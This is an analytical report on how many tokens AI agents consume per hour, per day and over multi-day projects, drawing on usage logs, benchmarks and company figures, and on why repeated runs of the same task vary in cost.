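The first row shows what an agent would use if its tools took no time. It is an upper limit for agents with TraceLab's average context and generation speed, but other agents read much more or less for each token they write. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (May 2026) measured average input-to-output ratios from 54 to 560. At TraceLab's speed, those ratios imply 9 to 92 million input tokens per hour of pure generation.

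Many short tasks come fairly close to the first row. In the TraceLab record, the median task duration was 38 seconds and the median token count was about 350,000. Tools typically took very little of that time. At that pace, an agent would read roughly 33 million tokens in an hour. This figure is approximate because the task with the median duration may not be the one with the median token count. The average of 19.7 million is lower because it includes the rare commands that run for many minutes.

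The last two rows are much lower because people accounted for 92 percent of the time sessions were open. Some developers left sessions open for days, and the longest one percent lasted more than 206 hours. Capping each pause at an hour removes most of that effect.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found long pauses in a much larger sample, 35,037 sessions from one day of a deployed coding agent. The median session spent only 20 percent of its lifetime running the model or tools, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. At TraceLab's active rate, a session that is busy 20 percent of the time would read about 4 million tokens per hour. This falls between the two rows with pauses, as expected, because a one-day record cannot contain pauses of several days.

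Once a person sets an agent to work, its steps usually follow one another quickly. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied two hours of traffic from a commercial coding agent on two large clusters. About 90 percent of cache reuse happened within roughly 100 seconds of the previous request that used the same text. The top quarter of sessions accounted for more than 80 percent of the tokens, so an average hourly rate mostly describes heavy sessions.

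### How the context changes the rate

At a constant pace, input per hour is proportional to the average context:

| Average context | Input per hour at 128 steps |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 4.1 million |
| 100,000 | 12.8 million |
| 154,000 (TraceLab average) | 19.7 million |
| 500,000 | 64 million |

Models generate tokens somewhat more slowly when the context is long. Zhu and colleagues found that the median speed in Codex fell from about 43 tokens per second with a context of 12,000 to 23,000 tokens to about 29 with a context of 185,000. Claude models generated 50 to 54 tokens per second over most of their context range and about 43 at 740,000 tokens. If generation slowed by that much at 500,000 tokens, an agent would read about 59 million tokens per hour instead of 64 million. A longer context would still increase the number of tokens read per hour far more than slower generation would reduce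 it.

The same agent can therefore use very different numbers of tokens in successive hours. Suppose its context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,800 at each step, as in the earlier examples. In the first hour, its context averages 134,000 tokens, and it reads 17 million tokens in total. If the model's limit allows the context to keep growing, the average rises to 365,000 in the second hour, and the agent reads 47 million tokens over the same number of steps. With a limit like Codex's, compaction would interrupt this growth near the end of the first hour.

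### Faster models and slower tools

Faster generation raises the hourly rate less than proportionally, because tools take up more than half of the active time. If the models in the TraceLab record generated text twice as fast, the average step would shrink from 28.3 to 22.6 seconds and input would rise by about 25 percent, to 25 million tokens per hour. Halving the tool time instead would raise it to 28 million. With either change, the agent would finish each task sooner and could start on the next, but the number of tokens each task needs would stay the same.

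Chang and colleagues measured this effect in an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. They compared two versions of DeepSeek V4 for the writing and summarizing. The Flash version generated 51 tokens per second and the Pro version 21. The test set took 14 hours with Pro in both roles and 10 hours with Flash. Flash was almost two and a half times as fast but cut the total time by only 29 percent, because the agent also spent hours converting documents into a searchable form.

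*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), a paper on running models for agents, argues that when no person is involved, the pace depends on the tools and on how fast the model writes. It treats the wait for the first token as negligible, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the writing time, but in the TraceLab record that wait averaged about 3 of Codex's 12 seconds of generation. Agents write so little at each step that a fixed delay of a few seconds matters.

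Some models generate tokens about twice as fast as others. In spot checks of OpenRouter's data, Epoch AI found speeds of about 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two speeds are close to what Zhu and colleagues measured in Codex and Claude Code.

Speed also depends on how many requests share the same chips. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, processing four requests together instead of one raised the time per token from 7 to 30 milliseconds. In another, a request with a 10,000-token context took 80 percent longer per token when it ran alongside two requests with 128,000 tokens each. An agent can therefore slow down at busy times even if its own work hasn't changed.

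The share of time spent on tools varies even more. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents need, ran 144 benchmark tasks with two models. Tools took an average of 20 percent of active time with Claude Haiku and 35 percent with GLM, excluding the time to set up each environment. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the simulated desktop took over 70 percent of the time for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and experiments took 90 percent for an agent that does machine-learning research. The table shows the hourly rate at each of these shares, using TraceLab's generation time and average context.

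| Share of active time in tools | Type of agent | Steps per hour | Input per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Benchmark tasks, Claude Haiku | 250 | 38 million |
| 35% | Benchmark tasks, GLM | 203 | 31 million |
| 59% | Everyday coding, TraceLab | 128 | 20 million |
| 70% | Operating a desktop | 94 | 14 million |
| 90% | Machine-learning research | 31 | 5 million |

The table shows only the effect of tool time, so it does not predict how many tokens those agents use. Benchmark runs, for example, have much shorter contexts. GPT-5.4 used 19,600 tokens per step in software repairs. At 250 steps per hour, that comes to 4.9 million tokens, a quarter of the TraceLab rate despite more steps per hour.

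A slow command reduces hourly token use only if the agent waits for it in a single step. Codex often runs long commands in the background and checks on them with a tool called `write_stdin`, which made up 22 percent of its tool calls. These calls lasted about 19 seconds on average, and the model read its whole context again after each one. If the model then takes 4 seconds to reply, an agent that only checks on a command can do so about 160 times an hour. With Codex's average context, it would read nearly 20 million tokens in that hour, as many as an agent doing ordinary work. If a single tool call lasted the full hour, the model would read its context only once.

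Claude Code can also use tokens while nobody is working with it. According to Anthropic, a scheduled task runs even in an idle session and sends the full context each time. With 150,000 tokens of context, a task that runs every five minutes would add at least 1.8 million input tokens per hour.

### An agent that never waits for a person

An agent that kept up the TraceLab pace day and night would use:

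| | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 470 million | 14 billion |
| Fresh part of the input | 20 million | 0.6 billion |
| Output tokens | 1.6 million | 48 million |

The estimate of fresh input is probably too high for such an agent, because half of the fresh tokens in the record came from steps that followed a user's message, and the agent would have no such steps. If every step followed a tool result, it would process about 11 million fresh tokens a day, but its total input would be the same.

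The total depends mainly on how large the context grows between compactions. With an average context of 110,000 tokens, as in the earlier compaction example, the agent reads about 340 million tokens a day. A model that can hold close to a million tokens might average 500,000 and would read about 1.5 billion a day at the same pace.

Chang and colleagues recorded 3,170 compactions in production. On average, each one took 156 seconds, read 176,000 tokens and wrote 5,000. An agent that compacts its context every 100 steps would do so after about 47 minutes of work and lose around 5 percent of its time to compaction. Usage limits, failed requests and idle periods would lower the daily total further.

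An actual fleet of agents offers a check on the estimate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports on Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI. His team of three used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests over 30 days, with about 100 instances of Codex. If all the instances ran without a break, the average hour looked like this:

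| Per agent and hour | Steinberger's agents | TraceLab |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or steps | 106 | 128 |
| Tokens per request or step | 79,000 | 154,000 |
| All tokens | 8.4 million | 19.8 million |

The pace is similar, but the contexts are only half as long, so each agent used about 200 million tokens a day instead of 470 million. The Decoder reports that the agents review proposed code changes, look for security holes and sort out duplicate reports. The contexts may be shorter because many of these jobs could start with a nearly empty one. The number of instances is approximate, and some may have been idle for part of the month. If the instances worked only half the time, each would have used 17 million tokens per active hour, close to the TraceLab rate.

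### Tokens per employee

Company figures show how many hours of work a person typically has agents do. Some companies report tokens and others report dollars. The table converts between the two using rates from the TraceLab record, where tokens cost an average of 73 cents per million at list prices, or about $14.50 per active hour.

The Claude Code figures come from Anthropic's cost guide. Meta's token total comes from The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, and its headcount of more than 85,000 comes from Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report on Uber's spending limit, and Gamereactor's *Rumour* describes a budget at Apple. The sources for OpenAI are its own *How agents are transforming work* (2026) and Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

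| Person | Published figure | Tokens per day | Equivalent active hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Claude Code developer | $13 per active day | 18 million | 0.9 |
| Nine in ten Claude Code developers | Under $30 per active day | Under 41 million | Under 2.1 |
| Average Meta employee | 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, whole company | 24 million | 1.2 |
| Uber employee at the limit for one tool | $1,500 per month | 68 million | 3.5 |
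| Apple engineer using a full budget | $300 per day, rumoured | 410 million | 21 |
| OpenAI worker at the 99th percentile | Over 60 hours of Codex per day | Over 1.2 billion | Over 60 |
| OpenAI's top user | 100 billion tokens per month | 3.3 billion | 169 |

The average Claude Code developer thus gets a little under an hour of agent work per active day. Anthropic's average covers companies that use Claude Code, so it is the best estimate here of ordinary professional use. An older version of Anthropic's guide, *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average of $6 per developer per day, with nine in ten developers under $12. Spending has roughly doubled since then, but token use may have grown by a different factor because developers have also switched to models with different prices.

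The difference between total and fresh tokens matters when a company sets usage limits. Anthropic suggests that an organization with 200 Claude Code users might request a limit of 20,000 tokens per minute for each user, or 4 million in total, because only some use it at the same time. An agent working at the TraceLab pace processes about 330,000 tokens per minute, but only 15,000 of those are fresh input or output. The shared limit would support 12 agents at once at that pace if it counted re-read tokens, and about 265 if it did not.

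Meta's average is close to Anthropic's, but this may be a coincidence. Meta's average covers all employees, including those who never used an agent. Developers at Meta also told The Pragmatic Engineer that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. An employee had built a leaderboard of the top 250 users, with titles such as "Token Legend". The Decoder reports a higher total, 73.7 trillion tokens in just over 30 days, and also says that employees inflated their use.

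Epoch AI estimated from the Meta total that each employee used about 1 million output tokens a day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. At TraceLab's ratio of 294 to 1, the same total would include about 80,000 output tokens per employee per day. The estimated cost also depends on the assumed mix of tokens. The Pragmatic Engineer calculates that Meta's tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or $15 per million tokens. If Meta's agents re-read as much cached text as those in the TraceLab record, the tokens would have cost about $44 million at list prices.

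Apple's reported budget of $300 a day is weak evidence of actual use, because it is a limit and most employees may use less. It is also unclear whether each engineer could spend that much. Gamereactor, which attributes the figure to the website WCCFtech, describes a daily budget for some teams. Epoch AI treats the budget as per engineer and converts it to about 5 million output tokens a day, but with TraceLab's mix of tokens it would buy about 1.4 million.

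OpenAI has published both its researchers' token spending and their agents' running time, which allows a rough check on the cost of an agent's hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens per day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For each eight-hour day of human work, the research organization ran agents for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour days).

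If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 per day and another four tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940. Dividing by 25 hours gives at least $38 per agent-hour, more than two and a half times the TraceLab figure. The researchers' agents may have used more tokens per hour, because of longer contexts or faster models, or their models may have been more expensive. It isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations from the published figures. The comparison also assumes that the spending and running time cover the same people and days.

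Longer running time can explain much of the recent growth in spending at OpenAI. Willison (2026) reads the company's chart as showing that median daily spending per researcher rose from about $150 in June to $600 in late August. Before June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the researchers' working time, but by mid-August it was three times as long. Running time more than tripled while median spending quadrupled, so the cost per agent-hour may have changed relatively little.

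## How many tokens do teams of agents and runs of several days use?

Software projects that run for days typically use billions of tokens, and one of the largest used trillions. Most of these projects use teams, in which one agent starts others or a program runs many agents side by side. Splitting a fixed number of steps among several agents usually saves tokens, because each agent works in a shorter context. But teams often use more tokens than a single agent because they take many more steps.

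### When splitting work saves tokens

The earlier agent, whose context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,800 at each step, reads 10.9 million tokens over 100 steps. Suppose a lead agent instead gives the work to five subagents, each of which starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and takes 20 steps.

| | One agent, 100 steps | Five subagents, 20 steps each |
|---|---|---|
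| Average context | 109,100 | 37,100 |
| Total input | 10.9 million | 3.7 million |
| Fresh part of the input | 198,000 | 271,000 |
| Input cost at Claude Opus 4.7's list prices | $6.60 | $3.41 |

The lead agent needs one call to start the subagents and another to read their reports, which adds only about 50,000 tokens if its own context is short. Total input falls by two thirds, but the cost falls by only about half, because the provider has to process five sets of instructions instead of one. (If the subagents' instructions are identical, some of them may be able to share a cache.)

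The example assumes that a subagent needs nothing the others have found. Real subagents often need shared background, such as the layout of the project or decisions made earlier, and they read it again at every step. If K steps are divided equally among m subagents, splitting saves tokens as long as the extra background for each subagent is shorter than:

g·(K − K/m)/2

This limit is the difference between the average contexts. In the example, it is 72,000 tokens, so there is room for a lot of background. For a task of ten steps, the limit is 7,200 tokens, which a few files could easily exceed.

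Subagents may also have to repeat work, such as searching for the same files. In the 100-step example, each subagent could take almost 40 steps instead of 20 before the team used as many tokens as the single agent. In the ten-step task, one extra step per subagent is enough to make the five subagents read more tokens than one agent would (327,000 compared with 281,000).

Splitting a task between agents saves the most tokens when the lead agent already has a long context. If an agent with 150,000 tokens of context carries out a 20-step search itself, it reads 3.3 million tokens. A subagent with a new context could do the search for about 740,000, and the lead agent's two calls to start it and read its report would add 300,000. The lead agent's later steps would also use fewer tokens, because its context would contain the report instead of everything the search returned.

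Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, divides its teams into planners and workers for a similar reason. Planners never write code, so their contexts do not fill up with details, and workers see only one narrow piece of the project. Wilson Lin suspects in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that, for large teams, this efficient use of context matters more than working in parallel.

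Some jobs are too large for one context. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a security check of 512 source files with about 2.4 million tokens of distinct text, more than twice what the company's single agent could hold at once. Doubleword concludes that a team can be cheaper for broad work that is easy to divide. The company was testing its own product, but its conclusion agrees with the calculation above, since separate files need little shared background.

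### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's research feature uses a lead agent to plan a search and several subagents to carry it out. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, three to five subagents usually work at the same time, and a separate pass adds the citations.

In an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become 76. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

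The team probably had a much larger token budget in practice, since Anthropic's teams typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. The formula gives about the same ratio if each subagent does almost as much work as a single agent would. For example, if five subagents take eight steps each, they read a total of 1.05 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as one agent that takes ten steps.

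Anthropic attributes the success of such teams mainly to using enough tokens. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find hard-to-find facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 percent.

These percentages describe a correlation, so they do not show how much a particular agent would improve if it could use more tokens. An agent that searches well may also search for longer. The 90.2 percent gain also does not show that a team is better than a single agent using the same number of tokens, because Anthropic does not appear to have held token use equal in its comparison.

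### Where a team's tokens go

*Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) measured token use at each stage of a software project. The projects were 30 small programs, ranging from a Fibonacci number generator to a chess game. ChatDev, a system that imitates a small software company with agents in roles such as programmer and tester, wrote them using GPT-5.

| Stage | Average share of a run's tokens | Input as a share of the stage's tokens |
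|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Coding | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Code completion (6 runs) | 26.8% | 47.7% |
| Code review | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Testing (12 runs) | 10.3% | 60.8% |
| Documentation | 20.1% | 80.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the averages for code completion and testing cover only the runs that included those stages.

Writing the first version of a program took less than a tenth of the tokens, while reviewing and revising it took 59.4 percent. Salim and Khatoonabadi attribute this to the agents passing the full code back and forth, which they regard as highly inefficient. However, almost half of the review tokens were output or reasoning, and some of that output was improved code. A single agent also has to check and correct its work, so the review share does not measure how many tokens splitting the work among agents adds.

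Across all stages, 53.9 percent of the tokens were input, 24.4 percent were visible output and 21.6 percent were reasoning. Salim and Khatoonabadi describe the ratio of input to output as about 2 to 1, but it is 1.2 to 1 if reasoning counts as output. The ratio in the TraceLab record was 294 to 1.

The size of the jobs probably explains most of this difference. ChatDev used between 17,280 and 40,000 reasoning tokens per program. If reasoning made up the average share of 21.6 percent, each program took roughly 80,000 to 185,000 tokens in total, less than an average benchmark repair. ChatDev also started from an empty project, so the agents had no existing code to search. The study covers one system and one model, and its shares are a poor guide to teams that work on large codebases.

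### Software projects that run for days

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. He reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and that the project cost just under $20,000.

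Carlini does not say whether the 2 billion includes re-read tokens, but the cost suggests that it does not. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for the next version, Opus 4.7. At those prices, the output would have cost $3,500. The total would have been about $5,000 if 95 percent of the input had been re-read, and $13,500 if none had been, both less than the reported cost.

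The missing $6,500 would pay for about 13 billion re-read tokens, or 8 billion if it also covered the surcharge for storing fresh input in the cache. The project probably processed 10 to 15 billion tokens in total, unless Anthropic charged more than the standard price for some requests. Carlini's figures show 14 input tokens per output token, close to the 12.5 in the TraceLab record when re-read tokens are excluded, which also suggests that Carlini's figures leave them out.

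Each of the nearly 2,000 sessions began with an empty context, and the agents spent a lot of time finding their way around the project. They also duplicated work. When they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Cursor's browser project was much larger. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents worked for close to a week, wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. The post mentions hundreds of agents at once, but Lin told Willison in an interview (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026) that the peak was about 2,000, with around 300 on each machine.

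Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system made 10 million tool calls in one week. Lin gives no exact token total, but that many calls makes trillions plausible. At 100,000 tokens per call, an ordinary context length for a coding agent, the total would be one trillion tokens.

A screenshot in Willison's post gives more precise figures for one of the machines. After almost 46 hours, it had sent 12.9 billion tokens to the models and received 514 million. Nine planners and 111 workers were active then. If 120 agents were active throughout, each sent an average of about 2.3 million tokens per hour and received about 93,000.

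The output is somewhat above the TraceLab average of 67,000 tokens per active hour, but the input is only about an eighth of the TraceLab rate. If these agents produced 520 output tokens per step, their average context would have been 13,000 tokens, barely enough for their instructions, so the counter may leave out some of the re-read tokens. The number of agents could also have been different earlier in the run.

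*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a far simpler browser, with 20,000 lines of code, that one person built with a single Codex agent in three days. Willison gives no token count, but even an agent that read 40 million tokens an hour day and night would have used less than 3 billion.

In July, Cursor published a smaller experiment that shows how much the choice of models affects a team's token use. Its agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from the 835-page manual. All four combinations of models eventually passed every test, but they used between 2.6 and 14.7 billion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The run in which GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the coding used the most. It cost $10,565, or 72 cents per million tokens. That is almost the same as the TraceLab average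 of 73 cents, so these totals almost certainly include re-read tokens.

Workers accounted for at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run and over 90 percent in most. The planner can still have a large effect on the total. Lin reports that Claude Fable 5 used far fewer tokens for planning than Claude Opus 4.8. But the workers Fable directed used several times as many tokens as those Opus directed, although both groups of workers ran on the same model.

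Poor coordination can waste much of a team's output. With an older version of Cursor's system, a team running Grok 4.5 made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, which caused more than 70,000 conflicts. It also wrote three separate packages for handling database queries. The new version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Lin does not say how many tokens went into the duplicated work.

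The Decoder also reports that 64 instances of an early version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in another programming language. They wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. If the agents had the same mix of tokens as those in the TraceLab record, and each token cost twice the TraceLab average, they used about 110 billion tokens.

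### Two individual reports

Developers sometimes publish the token total for a single unusual run. These totals show how many tokens a run can use, but developers chose to publish them because they were so large.

The more detailed one is baarse's *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*. A single Codex agent running GPT-5.5 spent 89 hours reorganizing existing code. It read 3.31 billion tokens, 98.7 percent of them from the cache, and wrote 4.3 million. The cached tokens made up about 83 percent of the estimated cost of $1,976.

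This agent read 37 million tokens per hour, compared with about 22 million for Codex in the TraceLab record. It made about 250 calls per hour versus 180, and its average context was 150,000 tokens versus 122,000. It wrote less than half as much per call.

The run is a good test of the earlier description of compaction because the agent compacted its context 87 times. The median context was 244,000 tokens before a compaction and 26,000 after it. Steady growth between those two sizes would give an average of 135,000, about 10 percent below the actual average. The estimate is too low because growth slowed from about 1,800 tokens per call over the first 20 calls after a compaction to about 900 per call between the 50th and the 100th, so the agent spent more of its time with a long context.

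The second report, rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, describes a team of agents. Claude Code ran for 23 hours on a single prompt and used 3.57 billion tokens. Its 22 long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion of these, an average of about 106 million each. The same developer reports a median of 79.8 million tokens per run, so this run used about 45 times the median.

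The table compares the projects by tokens per agent per hour, counting every hour from start to finish as if each agent worked without a break.

| Project | Duration | Agents | Tokens | Tokens per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, Carlini | 2 weeks | 16 | 2.1 billion, probably without re-reads | 0.4 million |
| C compiler, with estimated re-reads | 2 weeks | 16 | 10–15 billion | 1.9–2.8 million |
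| Browser, one machine, Willison | 46 hours | 120 | 13.4 billion, perhaps without some re-reads | 2.4 million |
| SQLite, The Decoder | over 4 hours | not published | 2.6–14.7 billion | unknown |
| Bun, The Decoder | 11 days | 64 | about 110 billion, estimated from the cost | about 7 million |
| One long task, rulestack | 23 hours | at least 23 | 3.57 billion | at most 6.7 million |
| Code reorganization, baarse | 89 hours | 1 | 3.31 billion | 37 million |

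All the teams are well below the TraceLab average of about 20 million tokens per active hour. One likely reason is that their contexts are shorter. Another is that the hours in this table include time when a subagent has finished early or is waiting for instructions, while the TraceLab average leaves out idle time. For planning a project with many agents, 2 to 7 million tokens per agent per hour is a more realistic starting point than 20 million, although this range comes from only a few projects.

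### Running a business and attacking a network

Long runs outside software development use fewer tokens, at least in the published tests. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. A run used more than 20 million tokens.

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, reports 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens per run. The word "output" is probably a mistake or refers to more than the text the model writes, because the agent starts with $500 and has to pay $100 per million output tokens, so 60 million would cost $6,000.

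The figure of 60 to 100 million tokens makes more sense as a count of all tokens processed. A run takes about 2,000 turns, according to a slide from Andon Labs, which created the test (AI Engineer, 2026). That works out to 30,000 to 50,000 tokens per turn, a plausible average for an agent whose context is limited to 69,000. Each model completes five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so testing one model would take 300 to 500 million tokens. We can't tell from the simulated year how many real hours a run takes.

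In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limited each attempt at an individual hacking challenge to 50 million tokens, and the average attempt cost about $10, according to AISI. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives a cost of about $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, $10 buys only about 12 million tokens, so many attempts must have ended well before the limit.

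AISI's simulated networks have a higher limit of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI averages the results of ten runs for each model. One network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. At the TraceLab rate, an agent would use 30 million tokens in an hour and a half and 100 million in five hours, but an agent with shorter contexts would take longer.

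AISI also compared the time people need for 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges with the fewest tokens any agent used to complete each one. This minimum rose with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

AISI's own rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These amounts rise much faster than the fitted curve. On the curve, going from one minute to a 40-hour week would multiply the minimum number of tokens by at most 2,400, which turns thousands into millions or tens of millions. Starting from 30 million tokens for the 20-hour network attack, the curve gives 50 to 60 million for a week's work.

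Actual runs can use far more than the minimum. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work in this benchmark that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

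## Why do runs of the same task differ, and can consumption be forecast?

When an agent fixes the same software bug four times, its highest token count is, on average, about twice its lowest. Small differences early in a run lead the agent to take different steps, and each extra step requires it to read the whole context again. Forecasts made before a run starts are therefore rough. They improve once the agent has taken some steps, and the total for a thousand tasks is easier to forecast than the total for one.

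### Twofold and thirtyfold differences

Bai and colleagues had each model attempt each of 500 problems four times. They report that, for a given model and problem, the ratio of the highest token total to the lowest averaged about two across the problems. The largest difference they found between runs of the same problem was 30-fold.

Two runs typically differ by less than a factor of two, which is the gap between the largest and smallest of four runs. If token totals follow a log-normal distribution, as quantities that vary by factors often do, two runs picked at random would typically differ by a factor of about 1.5. With that spread, a thirtyfold gap would practically never occur, even among the study's 4,000 sets of four runs. The thirtyfold case therefore probably came from a problem with much more variation than usual, or from a run that broke off early or got stuck. Bai and colleagues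 give no details of it, so it may also compare runs by different models.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) found a similar spread in a different kind of work. It had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with three identical runs for each combination of agent and model. In the median combination, the most expensive run cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. An agent called Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 for the same job. Caching also affects cost, but the $0.24 run got less of its input from the cache than the $0.47 run, so caching alone cannot explain the differences.

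### How small differences grow

A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, when the model should always pick the most likely token, identical runs can produce different text because tiny rounding differences in the chips' calculations can change which token ranks highest. These differences depend on the hardware and on how it groups requests.

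*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of the text. For one model, the median pair diverged at the 5th token at the model's normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

One of their examples is a repair to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, then diverged. One planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other planned to check Django's source code, searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

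Bjarnason and colleagues studied success rather than token totals, but the same process also changes how many steps a run takes. Total input grows faster than the number of steps, so even a modest detour adds many tokens. With the starting context and growth from the earlier examples, an agent reads 1.0 million tokens in 25 steps and 2.1 million in 39.

When the context is long, even a trivial mistake adds many tokens. Ouyang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long text. The model had an answer after one call, which used 131,000 tokens, but couldn't save it because an answer file already existed. It then made five more calls to inspect the file, replace it and check the result. Each call read about 130,000 tokens, which brought the total for the run to 787,000.

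Longer tasks offer more opportunities for such detours. Bai and colleagues found the widest variation between runs on the problems that used the most tokens. Scores on *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, also varied most on complex tasks involving several applications.

### Repeated work and failure to stop

Bai and colleagues also ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and found that repeated viewing and editing of the same files rose sharply with cost. Each repeat takes a step and can put another copy of the text into the context. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file for a second time halfway through a 50-step run, rereading that copy in the remaining 25 steps adds about 125,000 input tokens.

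Repetition may be a symptom as well as a cause, because an agent that has misunderstood a fault has good reason to reopen the file after its first repair fails. But some of the difference comes from how the models tend to work, since the models that used more tokens overall also used more on the 230 problems that every model solved.

The gap between models was wider on the 100 problems that none of them solved. Each model made 400 runs on these problems. GPT-5 used less than 200 million extra tokens in those runs compared with the same number of runs on solved problems, while Kimi-K2 used about 800 million extra.

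Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognize an unsolvable task, so they keep exploring and retrying. This fits the figures, but "unsolvable" here only means that none of the eight models succeeded. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into reasonable attempts at hard problems.

### Do expensive runs fail more often?

Agents succeed less often on problems that use more tokens, perhaps because hard problems take longer. To remove the effect of difficulty, Bai and colleagues compared each model's four runs on the same problem. The success rate rose modestly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the one that used the second fewest, then levelled off.

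*How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks at intermediate consumption, but its descriptions of what happens after the peak differ. According to the project page, accuracy falls at higher cost. The main results, which rank runs by overall cost, describe a plateau, though a separate analysis of output tokens does show a decline.

Neither pattern shows that using more tokens causes failure. Comparing runs of the same problem controls for its difficulty but not for chance differences between runs. An agent that starts with a wrong idea about the fault will probably make more failed repairs, use more tokens and be less likely to succeed. The runs that use the fewest tokens may do slightly worse because some stop too soon.

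In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, by contrast, runs that used more computing time for their experiments produced better programs. Among 312 runs, the rank correlation was 0.55 within each combination of agent and model. Computing time here means time spent running code, not tokens used. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer, so the correlation does not show that more computing time would improve a weak run.

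The two tasks also reward extra work differently. A software repair either passes its tests or fails, so further work after a correct repair gains nothing, while further work on a prediction program can keep improving it.

To learn how token use affects results, researchers have to change the amount of work an agent does and keep everything else the same. Sun and colleagues came closer to this by testing different effort settings, and found that more effort helped some models but not others.

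Whether success levels off or declines as token use rises affects when to stop a run. If it levels off, the run that uses the most tokens out of four is about as likely to succeed as either of the middle two, and stopping it for high token use alone would discard useful work.

### Human estimates of difficulty

SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates, grouped into under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour, with the number of tokens agents used. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings always agree and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.32.

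Token use overlapped considerably between the groups. Of the problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. Of those rated over an hour, 11.1 percent used fewer than the average problem rated under 15 minutes. A developer may know at once which line to change, while an agent has to search for it. An agent can also need few tokens for a problem that would take a developer a long time, if the model learned the code in training.

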